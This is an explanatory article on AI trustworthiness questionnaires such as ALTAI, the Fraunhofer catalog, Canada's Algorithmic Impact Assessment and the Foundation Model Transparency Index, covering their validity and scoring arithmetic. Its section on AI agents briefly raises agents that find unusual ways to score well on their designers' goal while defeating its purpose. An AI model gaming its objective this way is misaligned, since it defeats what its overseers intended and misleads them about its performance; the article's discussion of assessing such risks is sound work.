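# Trustworthiness questionnaires for AI systems: what they measure and whether their answers predict failures

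## What is an AI trustworthiness questionnaire?

An AI trustworthiness questionnaire is a fixed set of questions, called items, that people answer to judge how fair, transparent, robust and accountable an AI system is. Developers, companies that buy AI, outside assessors and ordinary users fill in these questionnaires. Regulators, buyers, insurers and the public then act on the results, which are often given as a score.

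*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) describes a Norwegian company that runs a website where people sell used goods to one another. The company bought a ready-made AI component that recommends products to shoppers based on their browsing, past purchases and demographic characteristics. Such a buyer ought to know whether the recommender treats different groups of shoppers fairly, whether anyone can explain its choices, and whether it holds up when someone tries to manipulate it. But the company's senior staff could not answer several questions about the component's internals. The technical lead said they had "bought standard off-the-shelf products". The supplier may well have known more, but the company had put the recommender in front of shoppers and had to complete the questionnaire.

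### Four kinds of questionnaire

The Norwegian company was completing a self-assessment, in which the organisation that builds or uses a system answers questions about it. Its questionnaire was ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, which a European Commission expert group published in 2020 for voluntary use. The team behind AgeX, software that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays, also used ALTAI. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) reports the team's lowest scores as 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. The developers responded to the first by adding a disclaimer to the software about respect for human autonomy, and they concluded that the five higher-scoring dimensions needed no changes. The same people therefore built the system, scored it and decided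 what to change. The disclaimer might raise the next score, but it does not make the age estimates more accurate.

Officials usually complete government questionnaires about a system they plan to introduce, and their answers give it a risk level. Canadian federal departments must complete one, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when they automate administrative decisions. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), the answers place a project at one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact, and the level determines such things as the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions. A high score largely reflects the stakes, so a careful team that automates decisions about disability benefits could score near the top, well above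 a careless team that automates something trivial and reversible. On some other questionnaires a high score is good, so anyone comparing scores has to check first what a high score means on each one.

Outsiders also fill in scorecards, usually about a company. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine AI companies from A to F in six domains. They used evidence on 37 indicators, most of it public, and the companies' replies to a survey. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers only what the developers of large general-purpose models disclose. Its researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The mean score was 41, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14. A company could score well by candidly describing a mediocre system. The researchers ask companies to submit reports about themselves, but only 30%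 of those they contacted agreed to in 2025, down from 74% a year earlier. For six of the 13 companies, the researchers had to gather the information themselves.

The last kind is the rating scale, on which users record their attitude to a system, typically by marking how much they agree with a series of statements. Psychologists wrote many of these scales for other kinds of machine, and AI researchers later borrowed them. A company can collect ratings from thousands of users without anyone reading a technical document, but the ratings describe the users' attitudes rather than the system itself.

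### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not that reliance is justified. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities, in the system and in the arrangements around it, that would justify relying on it. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness people perceive in it, and cite research in which people rated untrustworthy systems highly and trustworthy ones poorly. People who overrate a system may stop checking it, and people who underrate it may discard good outputs.

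Self-assessments and scorecards are meant to measure a system's trustworthiness, or some part of it, while users' rating scales measure trust, or perceived trustworthiness. If nine in ten users trust a medical chatbot, we still don't know its error rate. Researchers also confuse the two. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) screened 235 articles from two AI ethics conferences and reviewed the 43 that dealt with trustworthiness in substance. Across those 43, it found a "problematic conflation" of measuring a psychological state with measuring the system properties that would warrant it.

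The same review shows that researchers disagree about what makes a system trustworthy, even when they distinguish trustworthiness from trust. Some of the 43 papers base trustworthiness on transparency, meaning that people can see how the system works. Others base it on demonstrated reliability, even if the system is opaque. A questionnaire built on the first view would give a low score to an accurate system that nobody can interpret, while one built on the second would give it a high score. Transparency came up in 21 of the papers, robustness in four, and safety and reliability in three each. These counts may not reflect the priorities of the whole field, because one of the two conferences has "transparency" in its name. They do show how much a questionnaire depends on who picks its items, and Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that those with the power to define trustworthiness shape what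 it means.

Some philosophers reject the phrase "trustworthy AI". Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European expert group behind ALTAI, called it "conceptual nonsense" in a 2019 piece that appears as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He argued that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) traces the objection to the premise that trust requires a human quality that technologies lack, and warns that the phrase invites people to assign responsibility to things that cannot bear it. This warning is valid wherever a high score lets a company blame the machine. It has less force if trustworthiness is defined as justified reliance. People can rely on a bridge without thinking it has good intentions, while its engineers and inspectors bear responsibility for it.

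### Where ALTAI came from

The European Commission set up Metzinger's group, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, industry and civil society. In April 2019 the group presented guidelines under which, as the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines set seven requirements:

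- human agency and oversight, so that people keep making their own decisions and can step in
- technical robustness and safety, which includes accuracy and resistance to attack
- privacy, together with the quality and handling of data
- transparency about how the system reaches its results and what its limits are
- fairness, which covers unfair bias and access for people with different needs
- the well-being of society and the environment
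- accountability, which includes outside scrutiny and redress when something goes wrong

More than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot of the first list of questions in the second half of 2019, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). They commented through an online survey and a discussion forum, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI held fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The group's web version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the feedback under feasibility, content, structure and the relation to existing rules and best practices. In response, the group shortened the list, removed overlapping questions and used fewer adjectives that readers could interpret in different ways. These changes were sensible, but none of the four headings covers whether the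 answers matched how the systems later behaved.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version of *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* on 17 July 2020. The document opens with a disclaimer that the group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

### Judging the questions and the answers

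Trustworthiness questionnaires include both process questions, about what the organisation did, and outcome questions, about how the system performs. For example, ALTAI's guidance on fundamental rights includes a suggested outcome question about whether the system may discriminate against people on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin. The next is a process question about whether the organisation has processes to test and monitor for such discrimination. A company could truthfully answer yes to the second question even if its system discriminates, because testing for bias doesn't necessarily remove it.

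Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent assessors of the same system agree. If two teachers mark the same pile of essays and one passes most of those that the other fails, a pupil's mark depends on which teacher picked up the essay. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

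Suppose the teachers each pass half of the essays and agree on 80% of them. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the review by Mehrotra and colleagues, three researchers independently classified a quarter of the papers and reached an average kappa of 0.62. They reached 0.91 after about two months of discussing and correcting their discrepancies, which two outside assessors who never meet could not do.

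People can agree and still all be wrong in the same way, so a questionnaire also needs construct validity, which means that it measures the quality it is named after. A mathematics test made up of long, wordy problems may measure reading instead. Construct validity is harder to establish for qualities that nobody can observe directly. Cognitive ability is one, as Schlicker and colleagues note, and psychologists have to define it, write tests for it and then revise both. The same is true of trustworthiness. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), Scharowski, Brühlmann and their co-authors checked the trust scale that AI researchers use most often, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then rate the AI. The scale's designers had proposed that all its items measure one thing, but the answers fitted two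 better, trust and distrust, so a single total would mix the two.

Such checks are rare. Of the 43 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, 34 reported no explicit attempt to verify or validate their approach to trustworthiness. Surveys were the most common method among the other nine.

A questionnaire has predictive validity if its scores are related to failures that happen later. Similarly, if a driving test has predictive validity, learners who make fewer mistakes in it should have fewer crashes over the following years. If they have just as many, the test may still teach them something, but their marks won't help an insurer predict crashes. Testing this requires keeping the scores, waiting, and counting the crashes. Experts can't establish a questionnaire's predictive validity just by reviewing its wording.

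### Benchmarks, audits and the question of failure

People can answer a questionnaire without running the system, whereas a benchmark requires testers to feed the system a fixed set of inputs and score the outputs, for instance by comparing error rates across groups. According to *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024), which draws on 34 papers about ways of evaluating trustworthy AI, automated tests give consistent results but need a metric, and many aspects of trustworthiness have none. Questionnaires cover more aspects, but they take time and the answers may rest on limited information. A questionnaire can, for example, include a question about whether a company has a proper route for complaints, which no standard test will show.

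In an audit, someone checks whether claims are true by inspecting evidence such as test records, system logs and contracts. Roberto Zicari and colleagues argued in 2021 that ALTAI is a static checklist that does not validate claims or take account of how an AI system changes over time, and slides from Z-Inspection (2024) repeat the criticism. The critics offer a rival, expert-led method, but a self-assessment by its nature does not validate claims. In practice the categories overlap. For example, Canadian departments should be ready to produce documents that support their answers, and the evidence used by the Future of Life Institute's reviewers included benchmark results.

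People who buy, insure or regulate AI systems ultimately care whether a better score means fewer failures. A failure is an event in which a deployed system causes harm or does not do what people relied on it to do. There are reasons to expect some connection. For example, a team that has to write down how it tests for bias may notice that it has no such tests and start running them. But a better score may not mean fewer failures, for several reasons. The answers may be false, or guesses by people who, like the staff of the Norwegian company, have never seen inside the product. Another assessor might have given a different score. The questions may cover paperwork that has little to do with how the system behaves, and the system may change after someone fills in the form.

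## What do the questions ask about fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability?

To turn "fairness" into a question that people can answer, someone has to decide what could go wrong, how people would recognise it, and what evidence an organisation should produce. ALTAI gives its seven requirements and the finished questions, but few of the steps between them. The AI Assessment Catalog from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, sets out these steps. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, present it as a guide for developers and for the assessors who check their work. It consists of documentation requirements for developers, and a reader can easily turn each one into a question.

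### From a principle to a judgement

Suppose a company is building software that decides which job applicants to invite to an interview. Under the catalog's fairness chapter, its developers would work through these steps:

1. They start from the principle of equal treatment and rate how badly the software could affect people's rights if it broke that principle. Software that controls access to loans or university places rates high. If the rating is low, the developers can skip fairness.
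2. They turn the principle into risks by listing the groups that the software might treat unfairly. German equal-treatment law supplies the first entries, such as gender, ethnic origin, age and disability. They also write down which kinds of unequal treatment they consider acceptable. Age may affect an insurance premium, for example, but gender should not affect the price of car insurance.
3. They set a criterion, which consists of a mathematical definition of fairness, a metric that follows from it, and a target range for the metric. They have to justify all three.
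4. They describe their measures under eight headings, such as how they checked the training data for bias, how they tested the software on new data and how they will monitor it in use.
5. They supply evidence for each measure: a written explanation, a test report, a description of a process, or some combination. Only three of the eight headings call for tests.
6. They compare the results with the target range, record any shortfall and judge how well they have controlled the risk.

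Much depends on the criterion. The catalog lists 19 definitions of fairness, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same software. Group fairness compares the share of each group that the software invites. Equal opportunity compares false negative rates:

false negative rate = qualified applicants rejected / all qualified applicants

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of the men and 60 of the women are qualified. The software invites 40 qualified people from each group. The invitation rate is 40% for both, so developers who had chosen group fairness as their criterion could truthfully report that they met it. But the software rejected none of the qualified men, a false negative rate of 0%, and 20 of the 60 qualified women, a rate of 33%. However, the catalog requires developers to explain their choice of criterion and how they dealt with conflicting definitions, so an assessor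 can object to it.

The catalog sets no general pass mark because a threshold that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. For example, Poretschkin and colleagues cite a German standards roadmap that recommends machine translation scores of at least 35 out of 100 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. For fairness, the developers propose their own target range and could propose one that is easy to meet.

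Missing the target does not automatically mean failing, either. Assessors include the shortfall in a summary for fairness, then weigh it in an overall judgement across six dimensions. They may accept it at that point if it is within reasonable limits and the developers can show that trade-offs made it unavoidable. Assessors can also reach a favourable judgement before the software goes into use, when they mainly consider whether the planned monitoring would be good enough. That is sensible for a new product, but a buyer who reads the result a year later should check that the monitoring started.

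Assessors could disagree even about the initial rating. The catalog gives personalised advertising as an example of a low rating for fairness, but its definition of "low" excludes applications that process data revealing people's age or gender. The Norwegian company's recommender used shoppers' demographic characteristics. An assessor who followed the example might skip fairness, even though the definition would probably require examining it.

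### Fairness

ALTAI has no step like the criterion. The High-Level Expert Group on AI included 15 questions on unfair bias, counting follow-ups, all of them about process. For instance, organisations state whether they have a strategy for avoiding unfair bias, whether they consulted affected communities about the right definition of fairness, and whether they have metrics for testing the definition they chose. A dated strategy and records of the consultation would support a yes to the first two. For the metrics, an assessor would want a test report with results for each group, but even a report that showed a large gap between groups would support a yes, because none of the questions is about the result.

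The expert group that wrote ALTAI could have included a fairness metric. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 63 publications and found that fairness is one of the most researched of ALTAI's seven requirements, with many established metrics.

A team can truthfully report safeguards against bias even when its tool probably works less well for some people. In *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, Amram, Cignoni and colleagues (2022) answered ALTAI's questions for a tool that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in images of skin. They reported safeguards to detect and avoid bias, but in the same answer they wrote that the data would be biased on skin colour because melanoma is much more common in people with lighter skin. They considered the tool fair for people who resemble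 those in the data. Their answer includes no error rate for any skin colour.

An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance on a small group of patients. Suppose a tool for detecting melanoma catches 95% of cases on lighter skin and 60% on darker skin. If 980 of every 1,000 patients with melanoma have lighter skin, the tool catches 943 of the 1,000 cases. Its makers could advertise a detection rate of 94% even though it misses two in five melanomas among darker-skinned patients.

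Amram and colleagues concluded that yes-or-no answers are not enough, and that designers should explain why they chose one safeguard over another. Their own answer supports this, since readers of the form would not have learned about the bias in the data from a "yes" alone.

### Transparency

ALTAI divides transparency into keeping records that let people trace a decision, explaining decisions to users, and telling users about the system's limits. One item on records covers whether the organisation can trace which data the system used for a particular decision. An assessor can check the answer to this question, which isn't about performance, directly by picking a past decision and seeing whether staff can find the data behind it.

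The items on explanations and limits are process questions about whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users and told them about its technical limitations, such as its error rate. Copies of the explanations and warnings would support a yes, but they wouldn't show that users had understood them. Another ALTAI item covers whether the organisation regularly surveys users about their understanding, but the answer doesn't depend on the survey's results.

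A skin-cancer app could do all of this and still cause harm. It could store every photo, explain that it found no irregular border, and warn that it misses one melanoma in twenty. Amram and colleagues note that non-expert users tend to follow an AI tool's result even when it is wrong, and that a faulty tool can also mislead experienced clinicians. A user whose melanoma the app has missed may well not see a doctor, and the disease can go from its earliest stage to its latest in 8 to 12 months.

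These items are also hard to replace with outcome questions, because there is less to measure. McCormack and Bendechache found little research on how to score transparency, and no metric designed specifically for how well people can understand and challenge a system's decisions. Researchers often ask users how much they trust the results instead, and report that trust rises when explanations improve. But a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could also raise trust. McCormack and Bendechache also suggest checking whether developers use common explanation tools, but this would be another process question, and researchers have concerns about the limitations of SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used tools.

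### Robustness

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. A system may cope with one change but not another. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that classifies images. Testers may find that it stays accurate when they add a set amount of random noise to the pictures, but they would still know little about how it handles fog, blur or a change of lighting. An audit should therefore start from a specific claim that names the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions, and the minimum acceptable result. The auditor then judges whether the evidence supports that claim.

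ALTAI's items are much looser. Organisations state whether they have "red-teamed" the system (had people deliberately try to break or mislead it), taken steps to monitor and document its accuracy, and tested fallback plans for errors. These are all questions about process, and an organisation can answer them without naming a single attack, error rate or weather condition. Good evidence of red-teaming would be a report listing the attacks the team tried, which ones succeeded and what the developers changed as a result.

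A company that makes software for detecting pedestrians from a car could spend a year attacking the software, logging its accuracy and rehearsing what the car should do if the software crashes, all in a sunny place. It could then truthfully answer yes to all of these items. The software could still miss people in fog, and the fallback plan would not help, because the software would not have crashed.

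Some of ALTAI's robustness items cover neither process nor outcomes. One, for example, is about whether low accuracy could have dangerous consequences. Answering yes describes the stakes and doesn't count in the system's favor, which matters when someone adds up the answers.

The Fraunhofer catalog has a more detailed breakdown. Poretschkin and colleagues split reliability into five risk areas:

- errors on ordinary inputs
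- errors on corrupted or manipulated inputs
- inputs that the system was never meant to handle and should detect
- unrealistic estimates of its own uncertainty
- a decline in performance as the system or its surroundings change

An assessor who went through the catalog's lists of risks would be more likely to ask the pedestrian-detection company about fog, but would still have to think of fog, since the lists are explicitly not exhaustive.

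### Accountability

The accountability questions are about process. Organisations state whether independent outsiders can audit the system, whether suppliers, users and workers have a way to report problems, and whether the system has "redress by design", meaning that its designers planned from the start how people would detect and correct wrong decisions.

A company can answer yes when asked whether outsiders can audit its system, even if it offers them only the most limited access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish between auditors who can only enter inputs and look at the outputs, auditors who can inspect the model's inner workings, and auditors who can also see such things as code, data and internal test results. A finished audit report that describes what the auditor could see would be much better evidence than a promise of access.

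Other items are weaker still. For example, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asked whether the organisation had considered setting up an ethics review board. A company that briefly discussed the idea and rejected it could answer yes.

Suppose a welfare agency uses software to find people it has overpaid. Its appeals office can reverse any decision the software makes, so the agency answers yes to the question about redress. If the software sends out thousands of mistaken demands for repayment in a month, the office could need years to correct them. Some people would pay money they don't owe because they never learned that they could appeal. A question about outcomes might be "What share of wrong decisions does the agency correct within a month?"

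McCormack and Bendechache found that researchers had done very little to develop a metric for accountability. Since then, Owotogbe and colleagues have set out what audits of robustness should cover. They say an organisation should define who is responsible, how staff escalate a problem and who has to fix it, and that auditors should be free of conflicts of interest. Their list would help someone check whether these arrangements exist, but it does not measure how well they work, and the researchers have not yet evaluated it in real audits.

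### Principles or past cases

*Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (Dorton and Stanley, 2024) starts from cases in which people gained or lost trust in an AI system, whereas ALTAI and the Fraunhofer catalog start from principles. Dorton and Stanley drafted the list in 2023 for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. They argue that principles are too abstract to act on, because engineers asked to make a system "fair and governable" may not know what to do differently. They also cite research in which principles had little effect on how people develop AI.

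The two researchers gathered 67 cases. Eight came from their own interviews with people who used AI in fields such as defence, aviation and healthcare, 29 from earlier studies, and 30 from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. For each case they worked out what had affected people's trust, whether the developers could have done anything about it, and what questions would have prompted the developers to act. This produced 101 questions, which they merged into 53.

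In one interview, a user said that a new version of a system no longer displayed the raw data that people had relied on to notice things the AI had missed. Dorton and Stanley turned this into an item about what raw data users might need to check the AI's output, and how developers could keep it available. In another case, a handler accidentally pressed a button and a robot crashed through a glass wall and injured someone. The robot had an obstacle-avoidance function, but it was switched off, so asking only whether the robot had one would not have revealed the problem. The resulting item covers when users will expect safety measures to be active and how the system can ensure that they are.

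A well-known failure shows the advantage of working from cases most clearly. A company trained résumé-screening software on its past successful candidates, and the software came to favour men. One ALTAI item is about whether the organisation has taken steps to ensure that its data are up to date, complete and representative of the environment in which the system will operate. The company could have answered yes in good faith, because its past hires did represent that environment. The matching ELATE item is about how the data might fail to represent the current *or desired* state of the world. Anyone who answered it carefully would have had to notice that the company was trying to change its hiring habits.

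However, questions based on known failures miss the ones nobody noticed. A rejected applicant, for example, rarely finds out that the software was at fault. A list based on equal treatment can ask about disabled applicants even if nobody has reported a case, and it ties the questions to people's legal rights. Dorton and Stanley accept that principles help with some kinds of discussion, and they offer ELATE as a complement.

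They also treat the overlap among their 101 items as a sign that they were approaching saturation, the point at which new cases stop adding new items. This is weak evidence, because their 67 cases still yielded 53 different items. Examining another batch of cases and finding no new items would have been more convincing.

A more serious problem is that they selected cases by changes in trust. When they searched the incident database, they generally kept a case only if they could identify who had lost trust in which system. They made an exception for a driver who had expressed great trust in an autonomous vehicle and then died in it. Many other people must still trust systems that serve them badly, and a search for lost trust will miss most of them. Some of the lessons are also about winning trust rather than deserving it. One user said that a sleeker interface would increase their trust more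 than a better algorithm would, but a team that followed this advice could raise trust without fixing any errors.

Most of ELATE's questions begin with "How might", so a team cannot simply answer yes. Dorton and Stanley admit that a team can still write something superficial or declare an item irrelevant, and they ask teams to look for analogies instead. For example, an item about violent videos that reached toddlers might lead the makers of a maintenance system to think about who can see its classified data.

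Because the two approaches miss different problems, questionnaire writers would do well to draft from principles and then test the draft against past cases. If the organisation responsible for a case could have answered every question truthfully and favourably, the draft needs a better question.

### Bought-in models and AI agents

The High-Level Expert Group on AI meant its list to cover systems that organisations buy as well as those they build, and it suggests including procurement staff in the team that answers. But most of the items begin with "Did you", and often only the supplier has done the work they ask about, as with the Norwegian company's recommender. A buyer that answers no then gives the false impression that the supplier was careless, while one that answers yes on the supplier's word is making a claim that none of its own staff have checked.

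Outcome questions suit buyers better, because a buyer can measure how a product behaves without seeing inside it. The Norwegian company could have created pairs of fictional shoppers who differed only in gender, run them through its recommender and compared the results. The Fraunhofer catalog separates tests of the AI component from tests of the whole application, which includes the ordinary software around that component. A buyer could run the whole-application tests, but they take work, and the buyer has to know which groups to compare.

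Suppliers also change their products after the buyer has filled in the form. One of ELATE's cases concerns Tesla cars that began braking unpredictably after an update, and its list includes an item on how users will learn of updates and understand their effects. Owotogbe and colleagues came across the wider problem when they asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate 43 requirements for robustness audits, which they had derived from 74 studies. Although 81% of the ratings showed agreement, the respondents' comments pointed to the lack of a requirement on external components and supply chains that the organisation does not control. The researchers added one after the survey, so the respondents did not rate it.

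These questionnaires are even less suited to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and often use other software. ALTAI dates from 2020, the German original of the Fraunhofer catalog from 2021, and the first draft of ELATE from early 2023. Poretschkin and colleagues state that, unless otherwise noted, the Fraunhofer catalog does not cover applications built from several AI components. Assessors can examine each component separately, but the catalog does not address how they interact. For example, one agent might plan a purchase, another negotiate the price and a third approve the payment. Each might pass when assessed alone, and the third might still approve whatever the second sends it.

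ALTAI has an item on whether people can safely stop the system when necessary. A company whose agent sends emails and places orders could truthfully answer yes, even though stopping the agent would not recall the emails and orders it had already sent. Another item covers systems that find unusual ways to score well on the goal their designers set. This is a concern for agents, which may follow an instruction literally while defeating its purpose. But the expert group made the item a follow-up to a question about whether the system continues to learn while in use. A company whose agent finished learning before release would answer no and could skip the follow-up, although the agent may already have learned such methods in training.

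ELATE comes closer with an item about how users can keep track of the AI's plans and how the AI might make it obvious when it departs from them. For an agent, the evidence could be a log that lists each planned step beside what the agent did. An assessor could then count the departures and how many a person noticed in time to intervene.

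## How do the answers become a score?

A completed questionnaire contains yes-or-no answers, ratings and short texts. To turn these into a score, someone has to decide how many points each answer earns, how much weight each item or dimension carries, how to combine the results, and how to treat questions nobody could answer. These choices can determine which of two systems scores higher, even if everyone accepts every answer.

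### Two systems and three rules

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems that detect tumours in scans. Assessors have scored both from 0 to 1 on four dimensions. System A gets 0.9 each for fairness, transparency and accountability, but only 0.2 for robustness. System B gets 0.7 on all four.

| Rule | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.725 | 0.70 | A |
| Robustness carries 40%, the others 20% each | 0.62 | 0.70 | B |
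| The lowest score decides | 0.2 | 0.7 | B |

Under the second rule, A's score is (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.9), or 0.62. If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, the two systems tie when robustness gets two-sevenths of the total, about 29%. A committee that gave robustness 25% would buy A and one that gave it 30% would buy B, though few committees could explain why one weight was right and the other wrong.

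An average lets a strong dimension make up for a weak one. That would be a mistake here, because A might stop working properly when the hospital replaces its scanner, and clear explanations and a good complaints procedure would not keep it from missing tumours. A's weakness would matter much less if the two systems recommended films.

Using the lowest score as the overall score avoids this problem but ignores the other three scores. A system with 0.9 on three dimensions and 0.69 on the fourth would rank below System B. As a compromise, assessors can use the geometric mean, multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root. System A then gets 0.62, and any system with a zero on one dimension gets zero overall.

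### ALTAI's seven-axis chart

When an organisation completes ALTAI online, the tool draws a chart with one axis for each of the seven requirements and lists recommendations. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, questions on a white background are for describing the system, answers to blue questions contribute to the recommendations, and red text marks where the organisation rates its own compliance with a requirement.

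The tool doesn't tell users how much each answer contributes to the chart or what it does with free-text answers, according to *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence: A review and recommendations* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023). If a company's transparency score falls after an update, its staff can't work out which answer lowered it.

Radclyffe and his co-authors also criticise the tool for not scoring the assessment of fundamental rights, which they call an urgent oversight. The tool recommends that organisations first assess whether their system might discriminate against people, harm children, breach data protection law or restrict freedoms such as peaceful protest. But skipping this assessment or doing it badly barely affects the chart. A company could even conclude that its system probably discriminates against an ethnic minority and still get high scores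 on all seven axes.

The tool also does not adjust for risk. As the reviewers point out, software that assigns aeroplane seats needs much less governance than software that helps fly the plane, but the same answers would produce the same chart for both.

Their other main complaint is that organisations can't compare themselves with their peers. They argue that a start-up's low score may be "entirely appropriate" for its size, but that the start-up would hesitate to publish a chart that made it look bad beside a multinational. Peer comparisons would help a company decide what to improve first. But a careless company would look normal if its competitors were careless too, and a start-up's faulty software can hurt someone as badly as a multinational's.

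A chart of this shape can also mislead readers, because the area inside the line depends on the order of the axes. On a four-axis chart, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 enclose almost three times as much area as the same scores in the order 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1. Readers can avoid this problem by reading the score on each axis and ignoring the area.

These faults matter more when an organisation shows the chart to customers than when it uses the chart as its designers intended. The High-Level Expert Group on AI describes the results as confidential and meant solely for finding areas to improve. Radclyffe and his co-authors consider the recommendations invaluable to organisations that don't know where to start.

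### Canada's risk points

The Canadian government publishes the arithmetic behind its Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives these maximum scores for the current form:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
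| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other measures to reduce risk | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The raw score is the department's risk points as a percentage of the maximum, 169. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% of the raw score. The final score places the project at Level I (0% to 25%), Level II (26% to 50%), Level III (51% to 75%) or Level IV (76% to 100%).

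Suppose a project has a raw score of 54%, which is Level III, or high impact. With enough mitigation points, its score becomes:

54% × 0.85 = 45.9%

The project drops to Level II, moderate impact, and some of the government's requirements become lighter. A project with a raw score of 70% would get the same deduction but stay at Level III, with a final score of 59.5%. The deduction therefore lowers the level only for projects whose raw score is slightly above a boundary.

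The deduction requires at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6, so a department with 62 points gets the whole deduction, while one with 61 gets nothing, the same as a department with no safeguards. A department that consulted nobody would lose 10 points but could still score 67, or 87% of the maximum, and get the deduction. If a department adds safeguards later, its level stays the same until it completes a new assessment.

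Officials decide how many points each question is worth by judging how important it is compared with the others, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group. For example, a system gets more points if it uses personal data. The questions about data are worth up to 55 points in total, and those about the system's impact on things such as people's rights, health and income are worth up to 52.

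A project could therefore get the maximum score for both impact and the decision itself and still be rated "moderate impact". With no points for anything else, it would have 60 of the 169 points, or 36%. No real project is likely to score zero on everything else, but the example shows how far low scores on technical questions can lower the rating of a project that poses a serious risk to people.

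An earlier version of the form, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. Officials have adjusted the scoring as they added more questions, so comparing an old result with a new one requires knowing which version each department used.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Stanford index has a simpler rule, giving a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough information. Two researchers score every indicator separately and settle their differences by discussion (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The researchers then send the company its draft result and consider its response. In 2025 this stage raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort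 its staff put into the exchange.

Because every indicator is worth one point, a topic's weight depends on how many indicators it has. The 2025 edition has 12 indicators on how companies acquired their data, nine on computing and its environmental effects, and five on risks. A company can earn as much by disclosing how much water it used to train a model as by publishing its evaluation of the model's risks.

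The index's average has moved a great deal in three editions:

| Edition | Companies | Who prepared the reports | Indicators | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | The original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | The same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 55 new, 36 adapted, nine unchanged | 40.69 | 95 |

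Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in who prepared the reports. Companies used them to disclose information they had not published before, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The index therefore prompted a real gain in transparency.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because both the criteria and the companies changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the announcement by the university's AI institute, gives the drop as 58 to 40 and mentions the change in criteria. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell only from about 55 to 49. The five companies that left the index after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The change of companies therefore accounts for about 11 of the 17 points.

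The remaining six points can't be attributed to secrecy alone either, because the researchers had made several indicators stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, also stopped preparing their own reports. Reports prepared by the researchers score about half as much on average as those prepared by companies, partly because outsiders can't find information that a company has never published. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell by only about two points, but IBM rose by 31 points and Meta fell by 29.

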